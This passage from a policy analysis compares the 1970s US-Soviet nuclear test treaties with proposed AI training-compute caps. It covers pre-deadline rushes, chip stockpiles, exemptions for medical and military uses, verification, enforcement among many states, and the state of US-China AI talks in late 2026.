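Data from a nuclear test can last for decades too, but a government still had to turn it into warheads, which took scarce nuclear material, specialised factories and several years. If the W78 was one of the three warheads, it went from its last tests to production in about three years. A company can use a finished model the same day and copy it at almost no cost. If the company publishes the model's parameters before the deadline, no one can recall them under a later rule.

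MIRI's limit on further training slightly reduces the reward for training a large model before the deadline. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit of 10^23 FLOP is only a thousandth of the original run. But a developer that knew about the limit would try to do its reinforcement learning and other post-training before the deadline as well.

A rush to train models before an AI cap takes effect could produce the system the cap was meant to prevent, whereas the rush before the 1976 deadline meant only a few more large underground explosions. For people who think this is a serious possibility, a long transition is worse than a somewhat higher cap.

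### What could governments do about the race?

Governments could ban training above the cap immediately when they sign, or even when they begin negotiating. In 1974 Moscow proposed a moratorium on all nuclear tests while it and Washington worked out a full ban. Washington rejected the proposal, and Nixon called a moratorium "clearly one sided" because he thought the Soviet Union would restrain itself less.

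An AI freeze would raise the same fear, since no inspectors would be in place. It would also preserve the lead of whoever had just finished a large model. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the example above would cost about $1.5 billion. The company could use its chips to serve customers instead, so it might lose much less.

A narrower freeze could cover only runs larger than any a developer had already completed. Fewer companies would have to stop, and the freeze would still prevent the most dangerous runs. But trailing companies could use the time to catch up.

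Governments could instead set a retroactive cut-off date. They might announce that any model trained above the cap after 1 January would be illegal to use once the agreement took effect, even if the agreement came two years later. Finance ministries do something similar when they apply a tax change from the day they announce it, so that people can't rush to avoid it. A developer could still train a model above the cap in the meantime, but would risk spending money on something it could never use.

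To enforce a retroactive cut-off date, inspectors would need to know when each model was trained. Developers could register a hash of every existing model on the cut-off date, without revealing its parameters. Inspectors could then treat any large model as new unless it matched a registered hash or descended from a model that did. Companies that lost expensive models would probably sue or lobby for exemptions. The date would also have to come no later than the first public sign of the talks, or developers would rush to train large models as soon as they heard about them. A retroactive date would do nothing about a model that someone had already published or stolen.

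Limits on existing models would reduce the reward directly. Miotti's draft goes furthest, prohibiting the possession or use of any system above its cap, regardless of when it was trained. Governments would then have to shut down services many people rely on and search for copies of dozens of models that anyone could have downloaded.

A milder rule could require developers to submit their largest existing models for testing before continuing to use them. In the treaty version of MIRI's draft, the inspectorate's power to require tests explicitly covers models trained or further trained within the agreement's limits, but it doesn't clearly cover a larger, older model that nobody has trained further. Extending the power to such models would be much less of a burden than banning them, though current tests might miss a dangerous ability.

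Governments could at least observe the cap provisionally between signing and ratification, each applying it under its own law while its legislature debated the treaty. This would require some inspections from the start, because no instrument can check AI training from a distance as seismometers can check nuclear tests.

The 1996 nuclear test ban offers a partial model. Its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, but it can't conduct on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. Governments could similarly let inspectors start work at a few large data centres before an AI treaty is ratified. The risk is that this temporary arrangement would work well enough for legislatures to put off ratification.

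Schlesinger's quota idea could also bring rushed training into the open. Each country might complete one or two declared runs above the cap, with inspectors present, in return for stopping all others. Kissinger's objection would be much more serious for AI training than it was for nuclear tests in 1974, because one of the permitted runs might be the dangerous one.

### Chips bought before the deadline

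None of these rules would stop a company or government from stockpiling chips. Unlike a model finished before the deadline, a hidden cluster can keep producing new models. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could complete about 12 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, or one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the treaty version of MIRI's draft, inspectors would start tracking new chips from the factory only once the treaty took effect, so buyers would have a last chance to buy untracked chips before then. A buyer could spread its purchases among several companies and leave some chips off the register.

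The draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This should stop owners from hiding chips by claiming they scrapped them after the treaty took effect. But an owner could claim to have scrapped them the year before it took effect, and inspectors would have no certificate to check and would need older sales and shipping records to challenge the claim.

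The 120 days allowed for registration create another opportunity to exceed the cap. It would already apply, but inspectors might not yet know where the chips were. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. That cluster would be hard to hide, but a much smaller one could also exceed the cap before the register was due.

Stockpiled chips, even if fully declared, would give a country a head start if the agreement collapsed. A country with 100,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within about a month of restarting, while a country that had not stockpiled would first have to buy or build more. Governments that expected the agreement to fail would therefore want as many chips as possible before it took effect.

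The simplest precaution is to start recording chip sales as soon as talks begin. Governments could require these records before agreeing on a cap, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Sellers would have to disclose their customers, and some buyers would object, but no developer would have to stop a training run.

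## Can exemptions for beneficial uses be used to evade the limit?

On its own, the 1974 treaty would have banned a 300-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site but allowed the same explosion elsewhere in the United States to dig a canal. An AI agreement that capped training runs but exempted those for medicine could have the same weakness.

### Why peaceful explosions had a separate treaty

Engineers in both countries had tried using nuclear explosions to dig craters, release natural gas from dense rock and create underground storage caverns. By 1976 American engineers had found no use that was both technically feasible and economic, and they had stopped experimenting several years earlier, according to the Ford Library paper. The Soviet government was still running its programme and wanted to continue, but the US government wanted to be sure that the programme would not serve as cover for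 weapon tests. The negotiators did not have time to settle this before the 1974 summit, so they promised a second agreement "at the earliest possible time".

A peaceful nuclear device and a weapon use essentially the same technology. Without the second treaty, a laboratory could have tested a new 500-kiloton warhead underground in Siberia, called the explosion an excavation and collected the data it needed. The Ford administration therefore waited until the second treaty was ready before seeking Senate approval of the first. The Senate received both in 1976, and again on 28 June 1990 with their new protocols. Neither country could leave the second treaty while the first remained in force, so neither could reopen the loophole later.

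### How the 1976 treaty closed the gap

The most important safeguard was that a single peaceful explosion could not exceed 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapon tests, so a government gained nothing by calling a 500-kiloton test peaceful. The two governments agreed to consider larger single explosions "at an appropriate time", but never allowed them.

The 1976 treaty covered any explosion away from the weapon test sites and required it to serve a peaceful purpose. In an agreed statement, summarised in the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, the governments added that developmental testing of a nuclear explosive was not a "peaceful application". Even engineers who wanted a better device for digging canals therefore had to develop it at a weapon test site.

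The 1976 protocol also required more information for larger explosions. The yields in this table are planned totals, and each row's requirements add to those in the rows above it.

| Planned yield | What the other side received |
|---|---|
| Any | The purpose, location, date, yield and type of rock |
| Above 50 kilotons | The yield, position and depth of each explosive, and the timing |
| Above 75 kilotons | A detailed description of the geology |
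| Above 100 kilotons | A map and a list of the project's facilities; observers, if both sides thought them appropriate |
| Above 150 kilotons (groups only) | Observers by right, with instruments to measure each explosion |

The first notice was due 90 days before workers began placing the explosives, or 180 days for a total above 100 kilotons.

Observers checked the purpose of the explosions as well as their yield. They could compare the buildings and equipment with the project the host had described, and for the largest groups of explosions they could look around the area within 10 kilometres. They could not look inside the canister or see design documents.

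Soviet engineers had used nuclear explosions to put out burning gas wells, which couldn't always wait six months. In an unforeseen emergency, a country could give as little as 30 days' notice. Because this left less time to check the explosion, the negotiators set a lower yield limit of 100 kilotons.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974, less than seven weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first treaty, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had no intention of making weapons. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, said the device had been a bomb. India openly tested nuclear weapons the following year.

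India put the yield at 12 kilotons, and many outside estimates are lower. The 1976 safeguards would have done little about an explosion of that size, even if India had been a party. It would have had to give 90 days' notice and state a purpose, but observers would have had no right to attend.

That gap hardly mattered between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both could legally test a 12-kiloton weapon, so neither had a reason to disguise one. India benefited from the word "peaceful" because it let the government demonstrate a nuclear explosive without admitting to a weapons programme. A false label is most useful when an honest one would bring a prohibition or a penalty, as it would for an AI developer facing a cap that exempts some purposes.

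### Exemptions in the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues would let their proposed inspectorate grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto any of these. In the version of the agreement on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an exception would instead need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. If the council had only two members, both would have to vote for the exception, but on a council of three, two could outvote the third.

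Under the exceptions, the inspectorate can review runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with a presumption of approval. It can also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, and the draft sets no upper limit on their size. The developer would apparently still have to use only techniques from the approved list.

A presumption of approval for beneficial projects is close to the 1976 treaty, because it makes those projects easier without raising the limit. Permission to exceed the cap has no real nuclear counterpart, since the limit applied to every peaceful explosion, even one set off as part of a group.

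An exemption for safety evaluations could allow training that makes a model more dangerous. Testing a finished model usually takes little training, but a tester who honestly wants to know the worst it could do may train it further to draw out dangerous abilities.

Miotti's draft contains no exemption based on purpose. It would create an agency to research very powerful AI, but does not explicitly permit the agency to build a system above the cap while the prohibition lasts.

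Both drafts cover armed forces. Scher and colleagues would keep the cap at sensitive sites but relax inspections there, using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access. They admit that treating sites differently might seem unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

### Exemptions in European law

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. *Recital 24* justifies this partly by the special position of defence policy under the EU treaties.

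The EU AI Act's military exemption refers to "AI systems", whereas its research exemptions refer to "AI systems or AI models". The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a very large general-purpose model only to armies might still have duties under the Act, though a government could answer that the Act does not affect its powers over national security. A defence ministry that trained a model for itself might have no such duties if it never placed the model on the market.

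The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 extends the second exemption to commercial product development and cites support for innovation and scientific freedom as reasons.

A compute cap could not include the second research exemption, which covers development before release. All initial training takes place before release, so the exemption would exclude the activity the cap is meant to limit. The exemption makes more sense in European law, which mainly regulates what companies sell and use.

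These exemptions grew while the law was being written. The Commission originally proposed excluding only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. ECNL (2022), a European civil liberties non-profit, shows that a later compromise text from EU governments added national security and scientific research. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but appears to have left the military and research exemptions unchanged.

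It is also hard to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog. If a police force starts using a system that the army bought, the Act applies to the system and the police must make sure it complies, according to the text of Recital 24 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This works for rules about use, which can start to apply at any time, but it is too late to apply a training cap to a model that someone has already trained.

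The nuclear treaties limited military tests and made special arrangements for civilian explosions, whereas European law regulates civilian AI and exempts military AI. Rival governments could not accept a treaty with that military exemption, because the United States would have little reason to limit its training runs to 10^24 FLOP if the Chinese army could use 10^27.

### Can inspectors verify the purpose of a training run?

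An observer at a supposed gas project could look for wells and pipelines, but a data centre offers no similar evidence of its purpose, because the same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to write computer code. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, inspectors would see the code and data before approving a run. These are better evidence of purpose than a building, since a model trained only on chest X-rays will not learn to plan a cyberattack.

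The size of the run is also informative. Suppose a company applies to train a medical model with 70 billion parameters and has collected 50 billion tokens of medical text. Going through the text once would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

or about a fiftieth of the cap. To justify a run of more than 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to repeat the text almost 50 times, use a much larger model or add a great deal of other text. Inspectors should ask which. A company with millions of hours of driving video could use far more compute without leaving its subject.

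The harder cases are those in which the developer is honest about its purpose. A company building an AI medical assistant may have good reasons to train it on general text, because the assistant has to understand patients' questions, follow instructions and reason about unfamiliar symptoms. The model would also be able to do many things unrelated to medicine, so the range of a model's abilities matters more for a cap than its developer's intentions.

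The EU AI Act already uses a test of this kind. Recital 97 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. A weather model could take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and still fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Its developer would need no special exemption, but someone would have to decide how general a model must be for the rules to apply.

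A narrow model isn't necessarily safe. EvolutionaryScale says its protein model ESM3 took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train. ESM3 would be an obvious candidate for a medical exemption, because scientists can use such models to design useful proteins. But people worried about biological weapons would want inspectors to look closely at any larger successor.

### Can a narrow model become a general one?

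The owner of a model trained for a beneficial use can train it again for another purpose, whereas a peaceful nuclear explosion destroyed the device, so nobody could turn it into a weapon afterwards.

How much an exemption helps someone evade the limit depends on what the exempt model has already learned. A model trained only on X-rays has learned no language, so teaching it to hold a conversation would take almost as much training as starting again. A medical assistant first trained on general text has already had most of the training a general assistant needs.

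Suppose the inspectorate allows a medical assistant to use 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The draft would then limit later training to 1 per cent of the original run's compute, about the share that developers typically needed in 2024 to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The developer could use a tenth of that without asking anyone, and could also train a smaller model on the exempt model's answers.

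An exemption therefore has to restrict what happens to the model after training. The inspectorate could forbid further training without a new licence, control the use of the model's output as training data, and require the developer to keep the parameters in a monitored data centre. The draft leaves such conditions to the inspectorate.

### Three ways to treat beneficial uses

Governments could refuse all exemptions, keep the same cap for every purpose but make approval easier for some purposes, or license particular training runs above the cap.

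| Design | Example | What a false label would gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Miotti's draft | Nothing | Stops useful runs above the cap |
| Same cap, separate procedure | The 1976 treaty; the presumption of approval in MIRI's draft | Faster approval | Also stops useful runs above the cap |
| Licensed exceptions | Runs above 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft | A much larger run | Inspectors must judge each purpose and control the finished model |

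A single cap for all purposes looks like the best starting point. Specialised biological models generally need far less compute than general-purpose ones, so most would probably fit under 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could approve them quickly, and a mistake about a model's purpose would not let anyone exceed the cap.

Some valuable models would still need more compute than the limit allows. If governments want to license these, they could borrow several ideas from the 1976 treaty. They could cap exemptions at, for example, 10^25 FLOP, require notice months in advance, and have inspectors present throughout. They could also adopt their own agreed statement that training a general-purpose model is not a medical application, even if doctors will use it, and that developers may not try out new training methods under an exemption. For an emergency such as a pandemic, they could shorten the notice but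 allow less compute than for an ordinary exemption.

### Who would ask for an exemption?

There was never enough demand for peaceful nuclear explosions to test the safeguards much. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100, the last in 1988. The United States tried to release natural gas with nuclear explosions, but radioactivity made the gas hard to sell. Almost nobody outside the two governments' programmes depended on the technology. The 1996 test ban prohibited peaceful explosions too, leaving only a remote possibility that all its parties might later agree to allow them.

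Hospitals, drug companies, carmakers and universities already use AI, and many of them would have a good argument for an exemption. Patients might ask why a treaty should delay a treatment. Developers of general models could also request exemptions, because millions of people ask their products about health. The European exemptions grew even though the law there has a much higher threshold and does not ban training, which suggests that such requests might be hard to resist.

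More applications also mean more mistakes. If inspectors wrongly approve 2 per cent of applications, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 18 per cent with 10 applications a year but

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

with 100. A fixed number of licences a year would limit this risk. It would also make applicants compete with one another, so that a drug company would have a reason to point out that a rival's "medical" model was really a general assistant.

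## Can a two-power bargain work among many firms and states?

Only governments tested nuclear weapons in 1974, so Nixon and Brezhnev could each comply with the treaty by giving orders to their officials. An American or Chinese leader who accepted a compute cap would have to impose it on private companies, and the two countries would then have to persuade or force everyone else to follow.

### Two governments with their own bombs

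Universities and companies ran the American weapons laboratories under contract, but the government owned every warhead and approved every test. The Soviet state owned its entire weapons program. By the mid-1970s, the United States was testing weapons in Nevada, and the Soviet Union was testing them near Semipalatinsk and on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

The two countries were also roughly equal. In 1975 the United States had about 27,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 19,000, by later estimates, and each could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike. If one had secretly tested a 300-kiloton warhead, the other would have been in no immediate danger. It could have protested, waited for more evidence or resumed large tests of its own.

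France and China were outside the treaty, and neither had signed the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. In November 1976, less than eight months after the 150-kiloton limit took effect, China exploded a device of about four megatons in the atmosphere. In May 1992, with the treaty in force, China conducted an underground test that seismologists put at several hundred kilotons. France moved its tests underground in 1975, and even the largest seem to have been below 150 kilotons.

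Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union abandoned the limit in response. France and China each had fewer than 200 warheads in the mid-1970s, and a new Chinese warhead would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with about a hundred times as many. Both superpowers had also tested multi-megaton weapons years earlier.

A cap meant to prevent superintelligence can tolerate much less development outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would gain only that delay, and MIRI believes a superintelligence built by any developer, anywhere, would threaten everyone. Outsiders would matter less if the two governments only wanted to slow their own race.

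### Companies, rented chips and published models

Under the 1974 treaty, each government was responsible for tests at any place under its "jurisdiction or control". That phrase is harder to apply to AI. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 American-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre and started an illegal training run, China would have authority over the customer, Malaysia over the building, and the United States some influence over the supplier. Holding Malaysia responsible would be simplest, since inspectors would have to enter the building, but this would work only if Malaysia had joined the agreement.

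The United States already tries to control who rents advanced chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to these chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). So a country that supplies chips can restrict their use abroad, though the aim here is to keep China behind. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If he carried this out, there would be fewer American-owned chips in third countries, but foreign companies could still build data centres there.

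Governments cannot control models that have already been published. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that American officials worry about Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they are nearly as powerful as American models and much cheaper to use. If Beijing joined an agreement, it could stop Chinese companies from publishing more of these models, but people in other countries could keep training the ones they already had. Nuclear weapons did not pose this problem, because a third country such as France could not obtain a Soviet warhead and improve it.

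Companies can also learn from a rival's closed model. In September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If the accusation is right, American training runs have been helping Chinese developers keep up, and a cap on American companies would also slow their Chinese competitors somewhat. An American pause might then gain more than six months.

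### Why one number costs each side differently

The United States has more and better chips than China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with Beijing, said in November that the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. In September Trump put the American lead in AI at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump had an obvious reason to make the lead sound large, and his figure is two or three times MIRI's estimate from a year earlier.

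To see how a cap would affect unequal countries, suppose Country A can put a million H100-equivalents into one training run and Country B can put in 100,000. Both run their chips at 40 per cent of rated speed for 90 days.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run without a cap | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Largest run under MIRI's cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Number of runs of that size it could do instead | About 3,100 | About 310 |

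The cap removes Country A's entire advantage in the size of a single run, which is probably the advantage it values most. But Country A can still do ten times as many legal runs as Country B, serve ten times as many users and keep its older, larger models. Officials in both countries could therefore object to the cap, Country A's because it gives up their lead and Country B's because it makes that lead permanent.

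Skill in training efficiently matters as well as chips, and developers with few chips have more reason to learn it. If Country B's developers needed only a third as much compute for the same result, each of their legal runs would match a Country A run that used three times the compute. A cap would make that advantage decisive, because Country A could no longer offset it with more hardware.

If American sceptics were right that the Soviet Union led in very large warheads, the 1974 limit also affected the two sides unequally. But neither country needed such warheads to deter the other.

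Negotiators could try to spread the burden more evenly. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3, and governments could set shares of total AI computing in the same way. But Japan came to resent its share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States might offer China better chips in return for accepting the cap and inspections, but if the agreement failed, China could use them to train larger models.

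That trade would reverse current American policy. In September Bessent told Congress it was "very important" that other countries not get advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

### Few companies and few factories

If a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. Few companies could afford many runs of that size, and two governments could plausibly monitor them all. But thousands of companies and universities could pay for a run at MIRI's cap. The small number of frontier developers is therefore a much better argument for a high cap than for MIRI's.

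The supply of chips is a better argument for a low cap, because a small developer needs the same advanced chips as a large one. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Of the three companies that make their high-bandwidth memory, two are South Korean and one is American. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. A country shut out of this supply chain would need many years to build its own. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union each produced their own plutonium and warheads, so neither could have limited the other's tests by refusing to sell it anything.

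A bargain between the United States and China would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands almost from the start. MIRI expects that the agreement's governing council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because Beijing claims the island and objects when it joins international bodies as a state. But inspections there have a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has monitored Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan is not a member.

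The supply chain may not stay this concentrated. When Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, he conceded that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. (He has an interest in saying that the American controls work.)

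If China succeeds in building its own chip supply chain, a cap would be harder to enforce. Inspectors will need access to China's factories as well as Taiwan's, and a country that the United States refuses to supply might buy Chinese chips instead. The export controls that protect the American lead give China a reason to build that supply chain.

### What MIRI proposes for everyone else

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China govern the agreement at first, through its Executive Council. They want as many countries as possible to join but only a few to govern it, so that the council can change the rules quickly.

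Members would begin dealing with states that stay out by controlling exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment and working to stop smuggling. The 1974 treaty had no comparable measures. A closer precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear explosion to restrict sales of nuclear technology.

If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond in stages:

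1. diplomatic pressure
2. economic sanctions and visa bans
3. other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work

The last stage is worded vaguely enough to include cyberattacks, sabotage or an air strike. MIRI points out that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms control agreements.

#### Legitimacy

The 1974 treaty placed no obligations on Brazil. If Brazil joined MIRI's agreement, it would give up large training runs under rules written by the two countries that already have the best models. If it refused, it would lose access to chips and might eventually face sanctions.

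MIRI replies that a halt has to be global because one reckless developer could endanger people everywhere. That is a reason for countries like Brazil to follow the rules, but it doesn't justify letting only the United States and China write them. The argument for a small council is that emergency changes would take much longer if 100 governments had to agree. Other states accepted a worse bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons. MIRI would at least apply the same cap to everyone, although the United States and China would start with far more chips and larger models.

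#### Escalation

A mistaken accusation could do far more harm under this agreement than under the 1974 treaty. The Reagan administration spent years wrongly describing Soviet violations as "likely", which mostly caused bad feeling and delayed ratification. If a government bombed a data centre on equally weak evidence, it could start a war. The last stage of MIRI's ladder would be too dangerous to use against a nuclear-armed state in almost any circumstances.

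Force can also make a programme harder to find. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded a secret effort to build a bomb. AI developers could hide more easily, because a few thousand chips fit in an ordinary building.

MIRI argues that doing nothing is more dangerous, and considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who shares that estimate may reasonably accept a small risk of war, but would still want the members to agree beforehand on the evidence needed for each stage. A government that thinks the danger is remote would see an attack on a data centre simply as aggression.

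#### Defection

Each superpower could answer a breach of the 1974 treaty by resuming its own large tests. That threat helped to deter cheating, and carrying it out would not have been a catastrophe. If China broke a cap on AI training compute and the United States responded by training an even larger model, two countries would be moving towards superintelligence instead of one. Anyone who supports the cap for MIRI's reasons would need another way to punish cheating.

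The incentive to cheat also depends on what a government believes. Suppose it would gain G by secretly building a much more powerful AI that turned out to be safe, and lose L if the AI caused a catastrophe. If p is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and it ignores the risk of punishment, cheating looks worthwhile when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, a government that put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent would have no reason to cheat, even if nobody was watching. One that put it at 5 per cent would expect to come out ahead by

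0.95 × G − 0.05 × 9 × G = 0.5 × G

If the other countries had an even chance of discovering the project, but only after it had succeeded, the punishment needed to deter this government would have to do it more harm than G, the whole value of the prize. Visa bans would do far less harm than that.

MIRI's plan leaves existing chips in place so that people can go on using current AI, and MIRI accepts that a country could therefore break out quickly. If the agreement destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI is optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Because breakout could be quick, discovering a project before it succeeds is much more valuable than punishing it later.

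The bargain is more likely to work if leaders come to share MIRI's view of the danger, because a government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens gains nothing by building it first. MIRI says neither country was worried enough as of mid-2025. It also says the agreement might have to last for decades. The agreement would have to survive changes of government in that time, and one new leader who disagreed about the danger could end it.

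### Where governments and companies stood in November 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold further talks in November. Trump said the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He also told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A cap would require American companies to open their data centres to Chinese inspectors, so his unwillingness to open up may be an even bigger obstacle than his refusal to slow down.

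On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to slowing development, and in September he had said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

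Evidence of Beijing's position is thinner. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that in September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models and complained of fearmongering. This one-sentence paraphrase in a trade publication is weak evidence that Beijing would reject every limit, but it does suggest that the Chinese government was not asking for a slowdown.

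Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without giving details. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

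In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Trump rejected the idea. Amodei also asked for a narrow legal waiver for some safety discussions between companies, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Bessent described the companies' request as an exemption from liability and urged Congress to refuse it. Without some legal protection, American companies might find it hard to coordinate a slowdown even if they all wanted one.

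None of this is support for a compute cap. A government can fund verification research without intending to limit training, and a company can call for a slower pace without accepting a fixed limit or foreign inspectors.

| Who | What they have supported | A compute cap? |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Talks, incident alerts, exchange of testing methods | No |
| Chinese government | Talks, an incident channel, human control of AI | No public support |
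| Amodei, Altman and Musk | A slower pace of development | No shared FLOP figure |
| The Institute for Progress | Preparing verification measures through official talks | Its support for verification doesn't commit it to one |
| MIRI | Verification and a halt to more capable AI | Yes, at 10^24 FLOP |

Even the incident channel depends on private companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as one possible trigger. A cap would need the same kind of domestic law, plus inspectors to check the companies' reports.

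MIRI's staged plan also starts modestly, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and governments agree to limits only later. A working incident channel could therefore count as an early stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful about the later stages. He thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.
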